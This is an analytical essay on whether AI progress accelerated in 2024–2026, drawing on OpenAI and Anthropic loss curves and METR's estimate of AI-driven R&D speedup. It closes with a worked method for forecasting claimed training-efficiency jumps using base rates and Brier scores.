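We can roughly estimate the size of the jump. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Epoch AI's recent trend is 16.6 points a year, a figure quoted by Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90 per cent, so the earlier trend was about 8.7 points a year. OpenAI released o1 in full about seven months after GPT-4o:

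(142.5 − 127) / 8.7 − 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years

This mixes two versions of the index, but even a large error would leave the jump far below the ten-year threshold. The steeper slope mattered more, because each year it added nearly an extra year's worth of progress at the old rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that sort of test. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The other measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so they are good evidence that progress sped up on that kind of work but weak evidence about anything else.

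Part of the steeper slope may also be temporary. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when GPT-5 was new, suggests that companies were quickly raising the compute they used for reinforcement learning to match what they used for pretraining. A company that starts with reinforcement learning at 1 per cent of pretraining compute needs only two tenfold increases to match it. After that, the two can grow only as fast as total compute. If the extra progress had stopped at that point, the long-term trend would have moved forward by less than a year, by the comment's estimate.

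### Why did Anthropic speed up later?

The industry's record score can obscure differences between companies. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate in 2024, but they began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up.

The two companies each doubled their rate of progress once, more than a year apart, so the rate for the best available AI did not quadruple. nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that both accelerations came from the switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's arriving late.

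If that is right, a valuable method took more than a year to have its full effect at a rich and capable rival. DeepSeek had publicly described a version of it in January 2025, so knowing the method evidently wasn't enough. Anthropic had already gained something from this kind of training. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Competition spread the gain, but much more slowly than news spreads through a stock market.

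The rival explanation is that Anthropic's AI had started to speed up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

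The 80 per cent is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation was a non-AI factor that is hidden in the published report. nostalgebraist's comparison also counts against METR's guess. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration at OpenAI, because the assistants weren't good enough yet, so a similar acceleration at Anthropic could have happened without them too.

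The data don't settle whether Anthropic's progress jumped or changed slope. In 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a model family that replaced Opus as its largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that anyone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos with no other change. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Scores from unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. With so few models, the data are consistent with either a large change of slope or a smaller one with a jump.

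If the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's progress should follow a new, steeper straight line. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep bending upwards, both at Anthropic and at other companies whose AI is equally good.

### A steep fall in pretraining loss

The gains from reasoning models hardly appear in pretraining loss. Faisal gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

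| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but o3 was more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing when it appeared in February 2025. By then, journalists had already written headlines declaring that bigger training runs were no longer worthwhile.

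Then the loss itself began to fall quickly. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. A 2026 model then reached a loss of about 0.76 and began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

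OpenAI published losses for 13 models on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit two lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so those nine months put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend.

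Standard scaling laws don't predict an acceleration. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls along a power law as compute grows. Under the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. A model that starts 0.40 above the floor would improve by 0.12 with the first tenfold increase, 0.08 with the second and 0.06 with the third. So a company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year should see its loss fall a little less each year.

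A better method has the same effect as extra compute, so we can work out how fast compute and efficiency together would have to grow to produce each of OpenAI's slopes. Starting from a loss of 0.90, the answer depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which we have to guess:

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth that lowers loss by 0.022 | Yearly growth that lowers loss by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
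| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 25-fold |

The compute used to train notable models has been growing about fourfold a year. If efficiency also doubles each year, the normal combined growth is about eightfold a year. OpenAI's slow years fall far short of that on every line of the table, while its recent pace might be ordinary or very fast. These numbers are rough because Hoffmann's formula describes general text rather than OpenAI's code, but the slow years seem to need explaining at least as much as the fast one.

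### Could the measurement be misleading?

Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a file into 100 tokens and another splits it into 90 longer ones. If both predict the whole file equally well, the second model's average loss per token is 11 per cent higher, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. OpenAI made its change with GPT-4o in 2024, so the change can't have caused a break in 2026. But it could have hidden some progress in the slow years, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

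The philosopher Toby Ord has raised another concern, that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. Ivanov checked this by measuring the loss of 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three results rose and fell together, and the choice between them made little difference. This weakens the concern, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than these developers did.

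Ivanov also found that among models with the same loss, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. If OpenAI's models are similar, a sevenfold acceleration in loss reduction would mean a much smaller acceleration in capability.

### Two years of research at once

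gw's explanation for OpenAI's steep fall is a backlog, and the dates support it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model with the code name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud appeared in about March 2026, right around the break in METR's fit. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for a few bigger runs, some of them overlapping, on chips that OpenAI had accumulated while its earlier attempts were failing.

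gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis. The criticism is fair, because a failed scale-up would also explain why OpenAI's loss barely moved for nearly three years while the industry's compute and efficiency kept growing. Some of the fall in 2026 also only recovered lost ground. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released the year before.

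The choice of trend matters here as much as it did for the *Great Eastern*. Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. Against that average, nine months at the recent pace put OpenAI a little over one year ahead instead of four and a half.

A backlog partly supports the sceptic, since it means researchers were finding improvements all along. But it also shows how gradual research can produce a sudden gain. If OpenAI had used each improvement as it found it, its models' loss would have fallen in small steps. If it instead put ten improvements into one model, each making training 26 per cent more efficient, training efficiency would rise tenfold at once. Rivals and governments, who see only the finished models, would have no more warning than if the gain had come from a single great discovery.

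The backlog explanation gets weaker the longer the fast progress lasts. OpenAI can use two years of stored research only once, and its unused chips will run out too. Mowshowitz notes another gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased OpenAI model. A few bigger training runs could explain that gap, but several more like it would be hard to explain with research from 2024.

For now, a delayed catch-up is the best explanation of the break at OpenAI. There may also have been a lasting change of slope, but nine months of data isn't enough to show that.

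### What Anthropic's record adds

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the two curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Loss falls over time in both.

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. This is only one model, so the improvement might be the start of a steeper slope or just the result of an unusually large training run.

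Still, Anthropic's record is a useful check on gw, because a failed scale-up at OpenAI can't make Anthropic's loss fall faster. If both companies keep improving at an unusual rate, they probably share a cause, such as better chips or AI that helps with research.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, its successors in 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than fifty times what most of that year's Claude models used.

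The word "most" may leave room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Mythos and Fable could have used more. If they did, the sharpest improvements may still have depended on large runs.

Developers can also differ greatly in efficiency without outsiders noticing. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, reports matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading downloadable model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. Magic attributes this to improvements it had been compounding for a while. Anyone who looked at the downloadable models in August 2026 and asked why nobody had found a tenfold saving would have been wrong, because Magic had found one and not yet announced it.

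### What data would decide?

The most useful missing number is training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the x-axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI only trained bigger models. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods or better text.

That chart wouldn't show when OpenAI made each improvement, so it couldn't distinguish a backlog from a burst of new ideas. To tell them apart, the company would have to train models of the same size with the methods it had in, say, early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026. It should repeat the test at a few sizes, because some methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also asks AI companies to publish more data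 on how their algorithms have improved.

Outsiders will learn something just by waiting:

| Cause of the faster fall in loss | What we should see in 2027 |
|---|---|
| A backlog of research and unused chips | OpenAI's curve flattens after a few models |
| One new method, used by one company | That company settles at a lower loss, and rivals make a similar drop later |
| A lasting rise in spending | Loss keeps falling, but in line with compute |
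| AI that speeds up research | Loss keeps falling faster than compute explains, at several companies |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A company might use up its backlog of ideas just as AI begins to supply new ones, and its curve would then not flatten.

### Could pretraining follow mathematics in 2027?

Pachocki expects that advances in pretraining could soon help push loss down further. overfeed.news reports his forecast that an avalanche of fundamental advances, like the one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that AI itself would contribute to the discoveries. Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

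Starting from 0.76, a model would reach the range in about five or six months at the recent rate in METR's fit, but would need about three years at the old rate. The link between loss and ability is less certain than either date. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mathematics is one example of an ability that appeared at a particular level, but we can't infer from it what will appear at the next.

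Pachocki's comparison with mathematics is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to expect it. That AI hasn't already transformed pretraining is a poor objection, though, because OpenAI's models solved their first ten major mathematical problems only in August 2026. A new training idea needs small experiments, then larger ones, and then a full run that takes months. dprkay guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in the later stages of training. Even if AI had started finding important improvements that August, few of them would have reached a finished model by December. If the same models have had no visible effect on pretraining by the end of 2027, this delay will no longer explain why.

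## How can a forecaster test a claimed future jump?

Suppose a company announces that it will cut the cost of training AI tenfold by the end of 2028. A forecaster who wonders why nobody has done it already can work through seven steps:

1. State the gain, its size and its date.
2. Name the searcher that should have found it by now.
3. Grade the five search conditions (wish, route, means, independent attempts and a visible result).
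4. Start from a base rate, which is how often similar gains exist or arrive.
5. Adjust for the failed search, unless the base rate already includes it.
6. Ask what has changed lately.
7. Ask whether a weaker version would already show.

Research on forecasting supports starting from a base rate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the reasons people gave for their predictions in tournaments run for American intelligence agencies. The more accurate forecasters compared questions with similar past cases more often. For example, when one tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, while another speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. The link between these comparisons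 and accuracy is only a correlation, and just 15 of the 399 questions in that tournament were about technology.

Base rates can also be out of date. In 2022, 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with excellent records, took part in another tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, but both underestimated AI progress. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated it more. So a forecaster should ask what has changed before settling on a number.

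### Ten times cheaper than what?

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training. AdamW has long been the usual one for language models, and researchers often announce an alternative that is twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW after carefully tuning them all. None was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier claims had relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a small model.

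A claim therefore has to specify which method the new one is compared with, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair test of AdamW should tune. The claim also has to say whether "cheaper" means fewer training tokens or less training time. A model trained with Muon, the newer optimizer that NanoGPT contestants invented, can learn more from each token, but Muon needs extra calculation. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that AdamW was ahead on small language models when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of its training time.

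The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the size of the training run. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company uses its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Either measure is reasonable, as long as the forecaster chooses it before seeing the results.

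Here are three claims that are precise enough to test:

- **New optimizer:** by the end of 2028, researchers will publish an optimizer that needs a tenth of the compute of well-tuned AdamW at every scale. Anyone can test it on one machine.
- **Larger runs:** by the end of 2028, a method that saves nothing in runs up to today's largest will halve the compute needed for larger ones.
- **New way of learning:** by the end of 2031, somebody will build an AI that learns quite differently from today's language models and outperforms them.

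| Did the searcher… | New optimizer | Larger runs | New way of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| want it? | Yes | Yes | Partly, since most money goes to language models |
| have a route to it? | Yes | Unclear, since small tests look discouraging | Disputed |
| have the means? | Yes | No | Perhaps only recently |
| make independent attempts? | Some, though many are similar | None at the right size | Disputed |
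| leave visible results? | Usually | Often not | Probably |

The probabilities below are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### An optimizer that anyone can test

A forecaster can first estimate how likely it was, before anybody searched, that a tenfold better optimizer existed. If we divide the training recipe into about 15 parts, such as the network's design, the text and the optimizer, three have produced gains of roughly tenfold or more: the design, the text, and training on answers that a program can check. That suggests a starting estimate of 20 per cent. But those gains seem to vary with scale, and this claim requires a tenfold gain at every scale, so 10 per cent is more sensible.

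Thousands of researchers could have looked for such an optimizer, but many of them adjusted the same few designs. We can count their work as ten independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. We can also allow a 10 per cent chance of an obstacle that all of them shared, and a 5 per cent chance that anyone who succeeded kept it secret. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, we would then expect:

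| Situation | Claims |
|---|---|
| No such optimizer exists | 900 |
| It exists and somebody has published it | 83 |
| It exists and somebody is keeping it secret | 4 |
| It exists and everybody has missed it | 13 |

Nobody has published such an optimizer, which rules out the 83 cases in which someone would have. One exists in 17 of the other 917 cases, so the failed search has cut the probability that one exists from 10 per cent to just under 2 per cent. If half of the secret optimizers become public by the end of 2028, and researchers find a fifth of the ones they have missed, the probability of one becoming public by then is about 0.5 per cent.

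AI agents have recently begun to search for better training methods too. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes one whose changes improved on Muon by about 5 per cent and on AdamW by about 8 per cent when training a small model. The agents in *A-Train* (2026) speed up training by adapting both the learning algorithm and the code to a particular model and device, so the gains are useful but far from general.

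A weaker version of the claimed advance should also have appeared by now. If a tenfold optimizer is possible, we might expect a threefold one to have been found first, and developers would probably have adopted it. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon, whose advantage is much smaller than tenfold. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a 1.55-fold saving over AdamW for Muon and a 2.01-fold saving for a variant. Of the ten advertised speedups that Wen and colleagues list, eight are twofold and the largest is threefold. Patel and Han tested published improvements to training recipes from a six-year period, and together these gave only a 3.7-fold gain.

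If a forecaster halves the forecast because no threefold optimizer has appeared, it falls to about 1 in 400. A much larger cut would be hard to justify, because the same failed tests are evidence against both a threefold and a tenfold optimizer.

The final forecast would rise to about 1 in 80 if the chance of a successful researcher keeping quiet were 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent. AI companies keep a lot secret. Kaplan writes that they rarely share data on pretraining loss, and Pachocki says that OpenAI hesitated to publish its own because competitors would learn where it stood. But a company can't keep an optimizer secret for long if anyone can find it with one machine, so 5 per cent seems closer to the truth. "Why hasn't it happened already?" is a strong objection to this claim.

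### A method that pays only in larger runs

Nobody has yet searched where this method would show its value. A company might have spotted a promising trend in its smaller runs and told everyone, but suppose there was only a 5 per cent chance of that. If we began with a 50 per cent chance that the method exists, the formula for a failed search gives

0.5 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 49 per cent.

The objection barely changes the forecast, and the deadline matters much more. Suppose the method breaks even at the size of today's largest run, and its advantage then grows as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. It would then halve the cost of a run about 12 times as large. If compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, companies will reach that size in about 21 months. With an 80 per cent chance that a company reaches it before the deadline, and a 40 per cent chance that the company then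 tries the method in such a run and reports the saving, the forecast is 0.49 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 16 per cent.

We can check the 16 per cent estimate against history, though there are few examples. Training on checkable answers probably looked useless on the models of 2020, and the correction to Kaplan's rule would have saved very little compute in the language-model runs of 2017. The transformer doesn't qualify, because its advantage over the LSTM was already about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a figure Forethought takes from Gundlach and colleagues. Two examples in about 14 years imply roughly a 25 per cent chance of another in any two-year period, which is fairly close to 16 per cent given how rough both numbers are.

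Here the forecaster can vary the assumption about whether smaller runs would have revealed the method. With the same rate of growth, the method would cost 1.9 times as much as today's best method at a tenth of the size of today's largest run, and 3.6 times as much at a hundredth. A team that tested it at both sizes might notice that the cost gap shrinks as runs get larger. If there was an 80 per cent chance that somebody would have noticed and announced this, the chance that the method exists falls to 17 per cent and the forecast falls to 5 per cent.

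The sceptic has a better objection to a claim that such a method will give a tenfold saving by 2028. If its advantage grew with scale at the same rate as the transformer's, a tenfold saving would take a training run about 3,700 times as large as today's largest, which companies would reach in about 2032. Anyone who makes the claim needs to explain why this method's advantage would grow so much faster.

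### A different way of learning

Whether the failure to find a new way of learning is evidence against one depends on which years count as part of the search. Someone who thinks the whole AI field has been looking for such a method can cite seventy years of failure. Steven Byrnes, who expects such a method, can reply that until recently hardly anyone had enough computing power to test one properly.

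In work for Open Philanthropy in 2021, Davidson developed a way to forecast human-level AI from a record of failure, and we can use it here too. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A classic formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure. That would have given AI researchers a 50 per cent chance in their very first year, which is absurd. Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, f. In its simplest form, the chance of success within the next m years is

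m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

Suppose f, the first-year chance, is 1 in 20 and the deadline is five years away. If we count 70 years of failure, the chance of meeting it is 5/94, or about 5 per cent. If we start counting in 2021, we count only six years of failure and the chance is 5/30, or about 17 per cent. Changing the start date makes the forecast about three times as high. If f is 1 in 100, the start date matters less, and the chances are 2.9 and 4.5 per cent.

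These figures cover any arrival of the new method, sudden or gradual. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it would arrive with no useful weaker version a year earlier, the chance of a sudden arrival is about 5 per cent counting from 2021 and 1.6 per cent counting from the beginning. Ryan Greenblatt expects an inefficient version to come first, so he might choose a figure well below 30 per cent. Byrnes might choose 90 per cent, which would give a 15 per cent chance of a sudden arrival counting from 2021.

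Treating every year as an equal trial is crude. Researchers are probably more likely to find a jump in a year when thousands of AI agents help them than they were in 1975. This makes success in the next few years more likely than the formula suggests, but recent failures should also count for more than old ones.

People who accept all the arithmetic can still disagree about this claim by a factor of ten. They could narrow the gap by agreeing on what qualifies as a serious attempt and then counting how many there have been.

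### Mistakes that change the answer

The formula for the new way of learning already includes the failed search, because n is the number of years of failure. Someone who calculates a 5 per cent chance and then cuts it to 1 per cent because researchers would have found the method by now has counted the same failures twice. People make the same mistake with trends. If training efficiency has doubled every year, a forecaster who expects it to double again shouldn't lower that forecast just because the obvious gains are gone. Researchers had already taken those gains when the earlier doublings happened.

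Forecasters can also easily overestimate how much evidence a large unsuccessful search provides. If we had treated optimizer research as 1,000 independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each, and ignored secrecy and shared obstacles, the estimated chance that a tenfold optimizer exists would have been about 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 54. Small changes to AdamW test similar ideas, so a thousand of them do not amount to 1,000 independent attempts.

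Unpublished work can mislead a forecaster in both directions. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining began improving faster in February 2026, but outsiders didn't see the figures until November. A forecaster who asked in October why it wasn't improving faster would have missed an acceleration that had already begun. Companies also keep quiet about failures. If three of them have secretly tried a method and given up, the search has been more thorough than it looks from outside.

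The hardest mistake to avoid is explaining away every failed forecast, because after a surprise we can nearly always find a search condition that wasn't met. If a sceptic decides after each breakthrough that some new tool had changed the conditions, no breakthrough can count as evidence against the sceptic's argument.

### Keeping score

A forecaster can write down the grades and the forecast in advance, then score the forecast when the answer is known. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), plus the same calculation for the opposite outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that somebody who is always 80 per cent confident, and right 80 per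 cent of the time, scores 0.32 on average, roughly the middle of the field in that tournament. If both figures are 93 per cent, the score is about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. If you think a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, you can expect to score 0.32 by saying so, 0.40 by saying zero and 0.50 by saying 50 per cent.

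Anyone who says "no jump" every year will usually get an excellent score, and so will everyone else. To adjust for easy questions, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecaster's score with the scores of others who answered the same question. That helps, but it still can't tell us much about forecasts of rare events. If no tenfold optimizer appears by 2028, forecasts of 0.25 and 1.3 per cent will both score almost exactly zero, so we will learn very little about which was better.

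A forecaster will learn more from smaller claims. For example, they could predict whether an independent test will find that a newly announced optimizer cuts the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model by at least 20 per cent. Researchers announce many optimizers, so the forecaster would get answers much faster.

To test the argument itself, the forecaster should make two predictions about each claim, one before considering the failed search and one after. Suppose these are 40 and 20 per cent:

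| | Score for 40% | Score for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The claim fails | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| The claim succeeds | 0.72 | 1.28 |

If the second predictions score better on average over many claims, asking "Why hasn't it happened already?" has improved the forecasts. If they score worse, the forecaster has been giving the question too much weight.

The forecaster should choose claims by a fixed rule, such as taking every optimizer paper posted in a given month that advertises at least a 1.5-fold speedup. Otherwise, the forecaster will tend to pick famous ones. The record should also include other kinds of claims, because nearly all optimizers are easy to test, so they can't show whether the grades matter.

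The forecaster can then compare claims where the past search looked strong with claims where it looked weak. Suppose there are 50 of each, and one of the strongly searched claims comes true compared with eight of the weakly searched ones. If the grades were unrelated to the outcomes, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in thirty. A forecaster who starts in January 2027, collects ten new claims a month and waits two years for each answer could make this comparison in late 2029.
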